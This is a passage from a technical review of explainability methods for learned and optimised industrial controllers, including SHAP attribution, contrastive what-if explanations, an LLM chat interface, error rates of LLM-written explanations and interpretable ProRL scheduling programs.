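They address this by stating hypotheses in plain language, based on the reward and on knowledge of the plant, and then comparing the scores with them. The criticality hypothesis is that low stock of a part and ample stock of the others should both push the policy towards making that part. The set-up hypothesis is that having just made a part should push the policy towards making it again.

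| Part | DeepSHAP | Input x Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Type 5, made most often | supports both hypotheses | supports both |
| Type 8 | supports both, though set-up mostly in one direction | weak support for criticality only |
| Type 1 | supports both | supports both |
| Type 7, made least often | partial support for both | weak support for criticality only |

For type 5, the largest Input x Gradient scores were −0.17 for its own stock, 0.12 for the stock of type 8 and 0.10 for having just made type 5. All three had the expected sign. In another week, when the policy made only types 4 and 5, DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses again but Input x Gradient gave contradictory results.

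If the scores match the hypotheses, Fischer and colleagues would give planners the hypotheses instead of dozens of charts. A planner would read, for example, that the scheduler avoids changeovers unless another part is running short. If the scores match only in part, the engineer checks whether the hypotheses missed something about the plant, revises them and tests again, preferably on new data. If the scores still conflict with what people know about the plant, the attribution method or the policy may be at fault.

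This improves on reading charts afterwards, but the test was less strict than it sounds, because Fischer and colleagues drew up the hypotheses after studying the same recorded decisions that they then explained. The hypotheses also leave room to explain away contrary results. If having just made type 5 counts against making it again, for example, a shortage of another part can account for that. A stricter test would be to choose particular states in advance and predict which way each input should push the decision in each state.

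They also had to rebuild the network to use the attribution software, and the copy disagreed with the original in five cases. They didn't measure fidelity or show the explanations to planners in a study.

### Checking a controller against the physics

This approach suits process control better, because physics often determines in advance how a controller should respond. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues trained a policy to run three 30-kilowatt compressors at a tool manufacturer. They trained it in a simulator built from about two weeks of plant measurements. On a representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller by keeping the pressure lower.

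They examined the policy in three ways. The simplest was a perturbation test, which produces a plot that an engineer can read without knowing game theory. They held the pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step, and plotted the policy's output. The output rose with demand when pressure was low, and it jumped at the points where another compressor had to start.

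They then measured gradient sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when one input changes slightly, and averaged it over 800 random states. Finally, they computed SHAP values for 120 states. Both methods ranked pressure first in every set-up they tried, from one compressor to three, and usually ranked the nearest demand forecast second.

The SHAP values for single decisions show opposing effects that the rankings don't. With pressure at its minimum and no demand forecast, low pressure pushed the output up by 5.55 and the empty forecast pushed it down by 5.24, so the output ended up close to the baseline. An operator would see nothing unusual, but an engineer could tell from the SHAP values that two strong and sensible responses had happened to cancel.

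The two methods disagreed in one set-up, with three compressors and three forecast values. On a scale where pressure scores 1, SHAP gave the current level of one compressor 0.28 and the nearest forecast 0.27, while gradient sensitivity gave them 0.08 and 0.32. The scores differ because a gradient measures the effect of a small change and SHAP measures the effect of replacing the whole value, so neither is wrong. But if an engineer runs only one method, the choice of method affects whether compressor levels appear to matter.

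Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a policy after only five rounds of training, and a compressor-level input ranked highest instead of pressure. They take this as a warning that attributions mean little until a policy is competent. The result can equally be read as a success for SHAP, since the scores showed that the controller was responding to the wrong signal. But this was an easy case, because the barely trained policy's poor return would have revealed the problem anyway. A harder test would be a policy that earns a good return in simulation for a bad reason.

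In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025) studied a larger policy, with 36 inputs and 13 actions, for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. In simulation, the policy cut energy costs by 29% in the training year and 15.7% in a year it had not trained on. They computed SHAP values for one hot September day and focused on the decision to run one of the two chillers.

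Some of the scores are counterintuitive. Warmer water returning from the production machines made the policy less likely to start the chiller, because this water passes its heat to a second circuit, which the cooling towers cool. When the returning water is much warmer than the tower water, the heat transfers easily and the chiller can stay off, which engineers call free cooling. When the gap closes, the policy starts the chiller. Nobody had programmed the policy to use free cooling, and a list of inputs ranked by importance would not have revealed the strategy. To find it, Stobert and colleagues had to plot two temperatures together and know how the plant worked.

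Electricity price and weather were among the least influential inputs. A manager who expected the system to shift cooling to cheaper hours would want to know this before relying on it. But the finding comes from a single day and can't show what the policy does when prices spike.

### Explaining controllers that are not learned

Chemical engineers have had a similar problem for much longer with model-predictive control. Engineers write the controller's objective and limits rather than having it learn a policy, but operators can still find it opaque. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, describe operators who mistake a correct move for a malfunction and switch to manual control. The controller may move a valve to protect a variable downstream, and an operator upstream may see no reason for the move.

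In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) propose applying attribution directly to the controller rather than to a network trained on its past moves, because the imitation may lose critical information. Stoffel, Müller and colleagues apply SHAP to building controllers whose process model is learned from data. SHAP can show why the model predicts a warm afternoon, but the choice of action also depends on the objective and the limits.

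*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains an optimiser that recommends the pressure and speed of ore-crushing rollers. The method calculates how much the best settings shift when each input changes slightly, and adds up these shifts along a path from the old operating point to the new one. It takes about 8 seconds and gives nearly the same values as KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples, which takes 363 seconds.

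In their example, the recommended pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar. The operator's request for a slightly coarser product lowers it by 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore raises it by 0.5 bar. These scores are in bar, so an operator can compare them with the gauge. A language model turns them into a short text because the experts who tried the system did not find raw SHAP values useful.

The solver in a controller of this kind can also calculate a shadow price for each limit, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed by one unit. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) uses shadow prices to work out which adjustable variables the controller is using to hold which process variables. A learned policy network has no list of limits from which to calculate such prices.

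### Sensors that move together

Critics object that attribution can divide credit arbitrarily when inputs are correlated, as they are in most plants. Suppose two thermometers in one tank always agree, and a policy uses only thermometer 1 to open a cooling valve by one point per degree. The tank averages 60 degrees and is now at 80, so the attribution has to explain why the valve is 20 points further open than it would be at the average temperature.

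If the method fills in unknown readings independently, thermometer 1 gets all 20 points and thermometer 2 gets none. But this requires running the policy on states where one thermometer reads 80 and the other 60, which never happens in the tank. If the method fills in only readings that are consistent with the known ones, thermometer 2 alone reveals the temperature, so each thermometer gets 10 points. Beechey and colleagues explain that researchers defend both approaches.

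The two treatments answer different questions. The first shows an engineer which faulty sensor would disturb the valve, and the second shows what information the decision reflects. Adding up the scores of sensors that measure the same thing also helps, since the total here is 20 under both treatments.

This reply is weaker when the policy uses both sensors, because the policy's response to an impossible state may be meaningless. Fischer and colleagues found a few unrealistic points in their SHAP charts and suspect that impossible states caused them. Their demand figures already subtract the stock in the buffer, so the two inputs can't vary independently.

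Correlation also complicates the weather result for the cooling system. Outdoor air cools the water in the towers, so the water temperatures already contain much of the information in a weather reading. The weather inputs may score low only because the policy gets this information from the water temperatures.

### The choice of baseline

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the milling machine's baseline data came from a month of rush orders, A's due date would look ordinary and its score would move towards zero, even with the same policy and decision. A planner could reasonably ask why last month's orders affect the explanation of a decision made this morning.

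Engelhardt and colleagues computed SHAP values for six simulated tasks (a lunar lander and five moving robots) using background sets of different sizes, and compared them with values based on 1,000 states. Five states were enough to bring the error below the limit they considered tolerable, and picking representative states by clustering worked better than picking them at random. However, all the background states came from the same policy's normal runs, so the experiment does not show whether normal running is the right comparison.

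A baseline that matches the question works better. Darm and colleagues use an earlier operating point because their operators want to know why the recommendation has changed. For the planner, the baseline could be a recent morning when the policy did run the urgent job first. The scores would then show which differences between the two mornings changed the decision.

### What happens after the decision

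The hardest objection to answer is that attribution leaves out an action's consequences, such as the second changeover that the policy avoids by running B first.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that Shapley values for a policy show how inputs affect its decisions, but not how they affect its performance. Applying the method to Q-values doesn't solve this, because the scores then show only which inputs changed the estimate. If the best action is the same in every state, no input can improve performance by changing the decision, yet in their example of such a case an input still received a non-zero score.

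A greenhouse example shows what an attribution method can miss. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, ask why a model-predictive controller turned on the heating at 05:30. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around one decision, pointed to the cold inside and outside. Their own system also found, by solving the control problem again without the heating, that the greenhouse would have cooled to 17.5 degrees by 10:30, below its limit of 18.

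The method's explanations for the greenhouse scored 0.478 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with reasons people had written down, compared with 0.311 for LIME and 0.304 for SHAP. That is better but still modest, and the method needs the controller's objective and limits, so it can't explain a black-box learned policy.

Defenders of attribution can point out that some inputs contain information about the future. In the compressor study, SHAP attributed a large share of the policy's decisions to the demand forecast, which showed that the policy was acting ahead of demand. The attribution didn't show what the pressure would have been if the policy had waited.

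Beechey and colleagues go further and apply Shapley values to the outcome. Their method compares the return a policy earns when it acts with and without an input. This takes a lot of computation, so Beechey and Şimşek (2025) developed a faster approximation called FastSVERL in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*.

Ordinary SHAP values may sometimes be an adequate substitute. Engelhardt and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, inputs with large SHAP values also mattered more for the return. The exceptions tended to be fragile tasks, where a small change in the action can cause a crash. A reactor close to its temperature limit is fragile in the same way, so engineers should be most careful with SHAP values in that situation.

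Outcome scores could help an engineer decide whether a due-date feed is worth maintaining. A planner who wants to know what would happen if job A went first this morning would still need a simulation of that choice.

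## The case for answering "why not" and "what if"

A planner seldom asks for an explanation of a decision that looks normal. The planner asks why job B ran before job A on the milling machine because A is due earlier and the planner expected it to go first. A contrastive explanation compares the decision with the expected alternative, which researchers call the foil.

The main argument for this approach is that the foil, the alternative the planner asks about, shows what the answer can leave out. A full account of why B ran first would cover every job in the queue, the reward weights and many simulated shifts. The planner only wants to know what is wrong with running A first, which takes one sentence to explain: A would finish 20 minutes sooner, but the machine would finish its work 40 minutes later.

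Naming the foil also makes the question clearer. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) recount in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that the bank robber Willie Sutton, when asked why he robbed banks, said it was because that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. "Why B?" is ambiguous in the same way. The planner might mean "why not A?" or "why not keep the machine free for the rush order?", and these need different answers.

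Users of scheduling software ask such questions. *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) describes work with DecisionBrain, a French company whose software assigns jobs to mobile workers and plans their routes. Its clients often send it questions like "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?", which a client might ask because Ellen's route passes close to task 27. Answering by hand is slow because someone at DecisionBrain first has to study the client's problem and its solution.

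Krarup and colleagues tried to measure how common these questions are. They recruited 15 people online, none with a background in planning, and showed them animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, parcels travelling by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and the researchers classed 89.9% of them as contrastive.

That figure depends on a broad definition. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan at all, so the foil was leaving it out. Only 35 asked, as the planner does, why the plan used one action rather than another. Krarup and colleagues also mention a planning system for automated drilling, whose users at first mostly asked about the model as a whole. Questions about particular actions became more common once the users understood and trusted the model. A plant that has just installed a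 learned scheduler may therefore have to answer broader questions first.

### Changing the inputs or changing the action

There are two ways to answer "why not A?", and people often call both counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation, in the stricter sense, shows how the inputs would have had to differ for the same policy to choose A. A what-if comparison shows what would happen if A were chosen anyway, with the inputs unchanged.

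Under the reward used so far, with one point lost per machine minute and one per late minute, an accurate policy would have run A first in any of these cases:

- The machine was already set up for A.
- Job B took more than 40 minutes instead of 20.
- Switching back from A to B took less than 20 minutes instead of 40.

If B took 45 minutes, for example, running B first would lose 170 points and running A first would lose 165. An earlier due date for A would never change the decision, because the 20 minutes A would gain can't make up for the extra changeover. Knowing this helps a planner who was about to enter a false due date to push A up the queue.

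Software can find a counterfactual without a simulator by changing the network's inputs until its choice changes. But there are usually several counterfactuals, and many don't help the person asking because they require changes that person can't make. The planner can't make B longer at 10:00. The engineer might be able to shorten the changeover, but not this morning. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* that for a vehicle-routing problem, a counterfactual explanation might suggest changing the distances between places on the map. In a process plant, an operator can make some changes, such as adjusting a flow or a temperature, and researchers have built a counterfactual interface for a pulp mill.

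The what-if comparison is more useful to the planner. If A goes first, it is 10 minutes late instead of 30, but the machine needs a second changeover and finishes 40 minutes later. The planner may know that A's customer has a truck waiting, information the policy lacks. The planner can then decide whether finishing A 20 minutes sooner is worth the extra changeover, and accept or override the policy accordingly.

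### Forcing the alternative into a schedule

When an optimiser made the schedule, software can produce the comparison by solving the problem again. The method of Krarup and colleagues has five steps:

1. The planner asks why B runs before A.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: A must run before B.
3. It adds the constraint to the original problem and leaves everything else unchanged.
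4. The solver finds a new schedule.
5. The interface shows the two schedules side by side and marks the differences.

The planner can then accept either schedule or ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

Solving again is often quick. Krarup and colleagues tried 840 automatically generated questions on standard test problems about crew planning, warehouse depots and lifts. The median extra solving time was under four seconds for every problem, although the solver found no plan for 86 of the questions within its three-minute limit. On the harder problems, many of the forced alternatives were better than the original plan, because the solver had not had time to find the best plan and the added constraint happened to lead it to a better one. Sometimes, then, the answer to "why not A?" is that A would have been better, and Krarup and colleagues want the software to report this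 and show where the improvement comes from.

A solver that has to put A first may also rearrange the rest of the week, and the planner would then have to read through fifty differences. Zehtabi and colleagues deal with this in their method, CMAoE, by giving the solver a second objective. It maximises

α × (quality of the schedule) − β × (number of changes from the original)

where α and β are weights. A large β gives a short explanation, and a large α gives the best schedule that meets the request. On 100 small packing problems, the two settings gave the same quality and the same number of changes 67 times. On 100 small routing problems, they did so only nine times. A job shop is probably closer to the routing case, because moving one operation delays others. The choice of weights can then bias the explanation. An alternative restricted to few changes may be much worse than the best schedule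 with A first, so the original looks better than it deserves.

When no schedule meets the request, the solver in *Towards Explainable Optimization of Production System Configurations* (Kovács, Szádoczki and Karnok, 2025) looks for the smallest set of constraints to relax. In the paper's example, a small assembly line has 17 tasks. The cheapest design costs €38,450 and makes a product every 39.6 seconds, and the designer asks why it can't reach 39 seconds for the same money. In about a third of a second, the software finds ten answers, each of which relaxes one constraint. Seven remove a task, such as an inspection that staff could do before loading the parts. The others are to put a buffer between the first two stations, to speed up the second station by 0.6 seconds, or to renegotiate equipment prices. These answers are counterfactual explanations, and they are useful here because the designer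 can change the inputs.

### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues tested their method on 20 volunteers, mainly students, engineers, software developers and researchers. The volunteers imagined working in a warehouse and questioned its plan. All of them could see the alternative plan next to the original, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. That half's median satisfaction rating was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the others. This supports the highlighting, but the study can't show whether seeing an alternative plan is better than getting no explanation, because all the volunteers could see one.

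Zehtabi and colleagues did include a group without a real explanation. They gave 207 computer science students solutions to four problems (packing a shared store, allocating tasks, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles), all of which treated the participant badly. Some participants then learned how much worse the overall result would be if they got what they wanted. Others saw every change and who would gain or lose by it. A third group read only an apology saying that this was what the algorithm had generated. For the packing problem, the average ratings out of 5 were:

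| | Satisfaction with the solution | Desire to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| After the apology | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| After the overall loss | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| After the full list of changes | 2.77 | 2.97 |

The other three problems showed the same advantage over the apology. Participants were still not very satisfied, which is reasonable because an explanation doesn't improve a bad outcome. It was also reasonable that they had less desire to complain, because these solutions were optimal for the group as a whole. A learned policy's schedules aren't guaranteed to be optimal, and part of a planner's job is to complain when the schedule is wrong. An explanation that made planners complain less about good and bad schedules alike would get the same scores in this study but do harm in a plant.

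In a second study, with 40 computer science students and graduates, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their contrastive answers with counterfactual explanations. For the packing problem, contrastive answers reduced the desire to complain from 4.42 to about 3.05, compared with about 3.81 for counterfactual ones. For the wedding seating problem, the scores were almost the same, at 2.59 and 2.60. Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that people like contrastive explanations at least as much as counterfactual ones. The results support this, but the advantage comes from only one of the two problems.

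Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) also used a comparison group in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*. They built a program that schedules a washer, a dryer, a dishwasher, an electric car and a home battery over a week in which electricity prices change every hour. They analysed answers from 128 people recruited online, who judged schedules for two fictional households, one for Alice, who works office hours, and one for Bob, who works nights. In one group, 65 people saw only the recommended schedule. The other 63 had to ask at least five questions about each household by adding requirements, such as a different time window for the washer. They then saw the new schedule and how many pence it added to the bill.

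| Average rating out of 7 | With explanations | Without | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | yes |
| Satisfaction, Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | yes |
| Usefulness, Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | yes |
| Usefulness, Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | no |
| Easy to understand, Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | no |
| Easy to understand, Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | no |

The explanations therefore made people more satisfied, but there is only weak evidence that they made the schedules easier to understand. That evidence comes from people's ratings of their own understanding, and the study didn't test what they had learned. The explanations were also slow, taking an average of 117.5 seconds of computing per question. People who asked questions spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the others, and their most common complaint was the waiting. Two questions at that speed would use up the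 few minutes the planner has at the milling machine.

None of the three teams recruited planners or operators from a plant, and all of them measured opinions rather than decisions. The studies give good reason to think people like these comparisons, but they don't show that seeing one helps a planner choose better between A and B.

### Simulating the alternative for a learned policy

A learned policy has no written list of constraints where software could add "A before B". But if the plant has a simulator, an engineer can copy the current state into it, force the first action, let the policy make every later decision, and record the rewards. Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of the action's Q-value.

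One number is not much of an explanation, but the engineer can split it. The reward is usually a sum of several objectives collected over many time steps, so

Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

where rₜ,ₖ is the reward from objective k at step t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over runs that start in state s with action a and then follow the policy. Grouping the terms by k shows which objective gains or loses, and grouping them by t shows when. For the milling machine, again with no discounting, the split looks like this:

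| Points lost | B first | A first |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time, 10:00–11:00 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine time, 11:00–12:00 | 30 | 60 |
| Machine time, after 12:00 | 0 | 10 |
| Lateness of A, 11:00–12:00 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

The first hour adds the same number of points either way. After 11:00, running A first removes 20 points for lateness but adds 40 for the machine time lost to the second changeover. Feature attribution would leave out that changeover. The table shows lateness separately, so a planner who thinks its penalty is too low can multiply that row by three and see that A should then go first.

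A comparison like this shows whether B was a good choice, but not necessarily why the policy made it. The network did not run this simulation at 10:00. It may have learned to favour short jobs, which worked this time but will fail when the short job is the one that needs a changeover. Some researchers train networks to estimate each part of the return separately, so that the split comes from the policy itself. An engineer would have to retrain an existing policy to do this, but can run a simulation without retraining.

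### TalkToAgent

A what-if simulation is easy for an engineer who can write code and out of reach for most operators. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, put a chat interface in front of these tools for process control. It uses five agents, each a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with its own instructions:

- The coordinator reads the user's question and chooses a tool and its settings.
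- The coder writes program code when a tool needs it, for example to split the reward function into its objectives.
- The evaluator checks whether the code does what the user asked for.
- The debugger works out what went wrong when the code fails and sends instructions back to the coder.
- The explainer describes the resulting charts in a few sentences, using a description of the plant.

The tools include SHAP scores for the inputs, the split Q-value, and three kinds of alternative. Kim and colleagues call these alternatives counterfactuals, although all three change the policy's actions rather than its inputs.

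An action-based counterfactual fixes the action for a period. For example, a user might ask what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts, and the simulator would hold that voltage for 200 seconds before returning control to the policy. Earlier methods mostly changed the action for one step, which may have no visible effect in a slow process.

A behaviour-based counterfactual starts from a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive". The coordinator translates the word into a number α, and the system recalculates the actions as

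new action = last new action + α × (policy's action − last new action)

With α = 0.3, if the policy raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts at once, the conservative version raises it to 4.6, then 5.02, then about 5.3. An α above 1 makes control aggressive by overshooting the policy's moves. For "opposite" behaviour, a similar formula mirrors the policy's moves around its starting point. Control engineers often talk in these terms when they tune a PID controller, but a policy network has no equivalent setting to adjust.

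A policy-based counterfactual temporarily replaces the whole controller. For example, the user can ask why the plant doesn't use a simple on-off controller, and the coder writes one for the simulator to run.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated process with four connected tanks, a standard problem in control research. Two pumps supply the tanks, water drains from the upper two into the lower two, and the policy has to keep the lower two at their target levels. The flows interact, so correcting one level disturbs the other. At one point, the level in one lower tank at first moved away from its new target, which an operator could easily mistake for a fault.

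The explanation came from asking for the opposite behaviour. In the simulation, the first tank no longer moved the wrong way, but the other lower tank moved the wrong way more strongly, and overall control got worse. A "why not" answer should, like this one, confirm that the operator's idea would fix the visible problem and show what it would make worse elsewhere.

To test the coordinator, Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions and checked how often it chose the right tool. They report 96.7% accuracy for GPT-4.1, and their detailed results show 96.6% with tool descriptions alone and 97.5% with a few worked examples in the instructions. The smallest model they tried scored 85.0% without the examples and 88.7% with them. Most mistakes were on requests about behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could reasonably handle. GPT-4.1 also picked the right settings every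 time. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error, needed more attempts and gave up more often.

The 96.7% measures only whether a question reached the right tool, not whether the explanation was correct or useful. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, and no operators took part. They also wrote the test questions, and people who know the list of tools will tend to ask questions that fit it. An operator's question might be vaguer or fit none of the tools.

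Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since published *TalkToAgent* in *Computers & Chemical Engineering*. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Boggess, Kraus and Feng, extends "why not" answers to groups of agents that each act on their own learned policy, and also answers "when" and "what" questions. A factory with a separate learned dispatcher for each machine would need something similar, because job A may be waiting at the mill due to a decision made at the lathe.

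### If the simulator is wrong

Critics can object that a what-if answer is only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose the simulator assumes that switching from A back to B takes 40 minutes, but an experienced setter does it in 15. Running A first would then lose 115 points, fewer than the 120 lost by running B first. The policy still runs B first because it was trained on the 40-minute figure. The what-if comparison comes from the same simulator, so it supports that choice and can't reveal the error.

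The objection is right, but a planner has a better chance of catching the error in a what-if comparison than in a list of SHAP scores. The comparison includes a changeover from 11:10 to 11:50, and anyone who works with that machine will know whether it takes 40 minutes. Krarup and colleagues designed their method on the assumption that the planning model may be wrong and that a user may rightly end up preferring their own plan.

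The plant can also check the simulator's predictions for the actions it takes. If the simulator predicted that A would finish at about 11:30 with B run first, the engineer can compare that with the actual finish time. If such predictions are regularly 15 minutes out, the engineer knows not to trust the simulator on the alternatives either. Predictions for the alternatives remain untested, and they are riskier to rely on because a policy that nearly always avoids an action leaves the plant with little data on what that action does. The simulator may therefore be least accurate for the actions that operators ask "why not?" about.

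Explanations also need to account for chance events such as breakdowns. To show when rewards arrive, TalkToAgent simulates the most probable future, in which the mill would not break down. But if A's customer charges a large penalty for missing a noon truck, the planner needs to know how often A would miss it under each choice. The simulator therefore has to run many times with random breakdowns, and the interface has to show the range of results. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a real plant may not have a simulator. A plant that trained its policy in a simulator already has one, but someone has to keep it up to date as the machines wear and the products change.

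### If the text is wrong

A second objection is that language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and an operator in a hurry will read the sentence and skip the chart. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) measured how often such explanations are wrong in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They asked seven language models to explain decisions by policies trained on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each model received the state, the action, a score for each input's influence, and a description of how the actions work, including common mistakes to avoid.

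People then scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 for soundness (whether it was logically correct about the task) and for fidelity (whether it named the inputs with the most influence). An explanation got 0 for soundness if, for example, it claimed that firing the left engine corrects a tilt to the right, when it does the opposite.

| Average soundness, lander | Single answer | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
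| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 |

When they answered only once, the three large general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o) gave unsound or unfaithful explanations in 27% to 42% of cases. The top two models in the table, both reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, made almost no mistakes. In the self-critique condition, a model criticised and rewrote its explanation several times and kept the version it scored highest. For the smallest model, training on 500 good examples worked even better than self-critique, raising soundness from 0.48 to 1.90, which matters to a plant that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

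The high error rates came from older models. Current ones are much stronger, so a plant that installs a system now should expect far fewer such mistakes. Some of the risk doesn't depend on the model, though. Belouadah and colleagues could write the lander's mechanics and the common mistakes into the instructions, but nobody has such a complete list for a refinery. Their fidelity score also compares the text with the influence scores, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating influence scores that misrepresent the policy.

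Automatic checking is of limited help. Belouadah and colleagues had three language models vote on the quality of the explanations and compared the votes with human scores. The models caught 66% of the unsound explanations, and 80% after the researchers added more faulty examples to the test. They did worst on partly correct explanations, correctly identifying only one of the 12 that people had given a soundness score of 1. A typical example made one precise, correct point about horizontal speed, then added vaguely that the action "stabilizes rotation". The models tended to give such explanations full marks because they read well.

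The best reply to this objection is to give the language model less to do. In a what-if comparison, the simulator supplies the finishing times and the lateness, and the software can insert them into a fixed sentence such as "If A goes first, it finishes at 11:10 instead of 11:30." Lerouge and colleagues use templates of this kind for both questions and answers. The language model then only has to interpret the user's question, and an operator can spot a misreading if the interface restates the question before answering.

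Templates can't cover the policy-based comparisons in TalkToAgent, where a language model writes the code for the rival controller. If the model gives an on-off controller badly chosen switching points, the learned policy will win easily, and the explanation will be accurate but meaningless. An engineer should read the code before anyone relies on the comparison, or use the simulator to compare the policy with the plant's previous controller instead.

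## The case for policies that are readable from the start

An extracted tree, a list of influential inputs or a what-if comparison can each misrepresent the network that runs the machine. An interpretable policy removes this risk because the planner reads the same rule that makes the decisions. Staff can also change the policy's behaviour by editing the rule.

Suppose the engineer replaced the milling machine's network with one line:

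*Switch to the urgent job if w × (late minutes saved) is greater than (machine minutes added).*

At 10:00, running job A first would save 20 late minutes and add 40 machine minutes. With w set to 1, job B goes first, and the planner can see the reason and the number behind it. If the company decides that a late minute should count three times as much as a machine minute, the engineer sets w to 3, and job A goes first in the same situation from then on. With a network, the engineer would have to change the reward, retrain the policy and check it again.

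A tree from VIPER offers the same benefit if it replaces the network it imitates, but several newer methods never train a network.

### ProRL's small language

The most developed example in scheduling is ProRL, which Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, built for job shops. It produces short programs that choose which dispatching rule to apply in the current state. A program is either a single rule or an if-else statement whose two branches are themselves programs. There are five rules to choose from:

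- first in, first out
- shortest processing time
- most operations remaining
- most work remaining
- least operations remaining

Each "if" tests whether a weighted sum of five shop measures is greater than zero:

- LD, machine load balance: the gap between the largest and smallest machine loads, divided by the largest.
- AM, available machines: the share of machines that are free.
- AO, available operations: the share of operations that are available.
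- JD, remaining-time balance: the gap between the longest and shortest remaining times of the jobs, divided by the longest.
- ST, shortest-remaining balance: the same calculation for single operations that are not yet scheduled.

ProRL has to find both the shape of the program and the weights in its tests. It does this in two nested loops:

1. Start with a random program.
2. Make ten variants. For each one, pick a random point in the program, delete everything below it and grow a random replacement. If the point is a dispatching rule, swap in another rule.
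3. Hold the shape of each variant fixed and tune its weights by Bayesian optimisation.
4. Keep the best program among the variants and the current one, then return to step 2 until the training budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 4 are a local search, because each round only tries programs close to the current best. Bayesian optimisation suits step 3 because every trial takes a lot of computation. To score one set of weights, ProRL has to simulate a complete schedule, called an episode, and measure its makespan. Bayesian optimisation uses the trials so far to fit a statistical model that predicts the result for untried weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries weights that look promising or are poorly explored.

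### Working through a published program

Hu and colleagues print one of the programs that ProRL found:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
    most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0:
    least operations remaining
else:
    shortest processing time
```

In an example shop, half the machines are free, 40% of the operations are available, and the longest remaining operation takes ten times as long as the shortest, which makes ST 0.9. LD is 0.5 and JD is 0.6.

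| | Value | Added to first sum | Added to second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.000 | −1.110 |
| LD | 0.5 | 0.395 | −0.120 |
| AM | 0.5 | −0.420 | 0.830 |
| AO | 0.4 | 0.480 | 0.540 |
| JD | 0.6 | −0.504 | −1.188 |
| ST | 0.9 | −1.656 | 1.314 |
| Total | | −0.705 | 0.266 |

The first sum is about −0.71, so the program skips "most work remaining". The second is about 0.27, so it picks "least operations remaining".

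The table serves the same purpose as an attribution chart, but it is exact and needs no baseline. A reader can also use division to find how far an input must change before the decision changes. If ST fell below 0.72 and nothing else changed, the second sum would turn negative and the program would choose "shortest processing time". Below 0.52, the first sum would turn positive and the program would choose "most work remaining".

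### Whether a planner can read a weighted sum

A planner would struggle with this program at 10:00, though an engineer could check it in an afternoon. Reaching the decision takes ten multiplications. A screen can do the arithmetic, but the planner still has to know what the measures mean. Three of them have "balance" in their names but go up as the shop gets less balanced. ST also barely changes for much of a shift if operation times vary widely. If the waiting operations range from 1 to 99 minutes, ST stays at 0.99 until the longest or shortest ones are no longer waiting.

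A planner can also read a rule without knowing why it is a good one. Used alone, "least operations remaining" gave the longest schedules of the five rules in 13 of the 16 main groups of test problems. A planner who knows the rule's reputation would want to know why the program picks it here. The program shows when it picks the rule, but the only reason for the weights is that they gave short schedules in simulation.

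In the milling machine example, the planner who asks why A must wait would learn that its due date played no part, because ProRL's measures and rules don't include due dates or changeovers. This omission is easy to discover, and an engineer could add a lateness measure and an earliest-due-date rule to the language, then train again with a reward that counts lateness.

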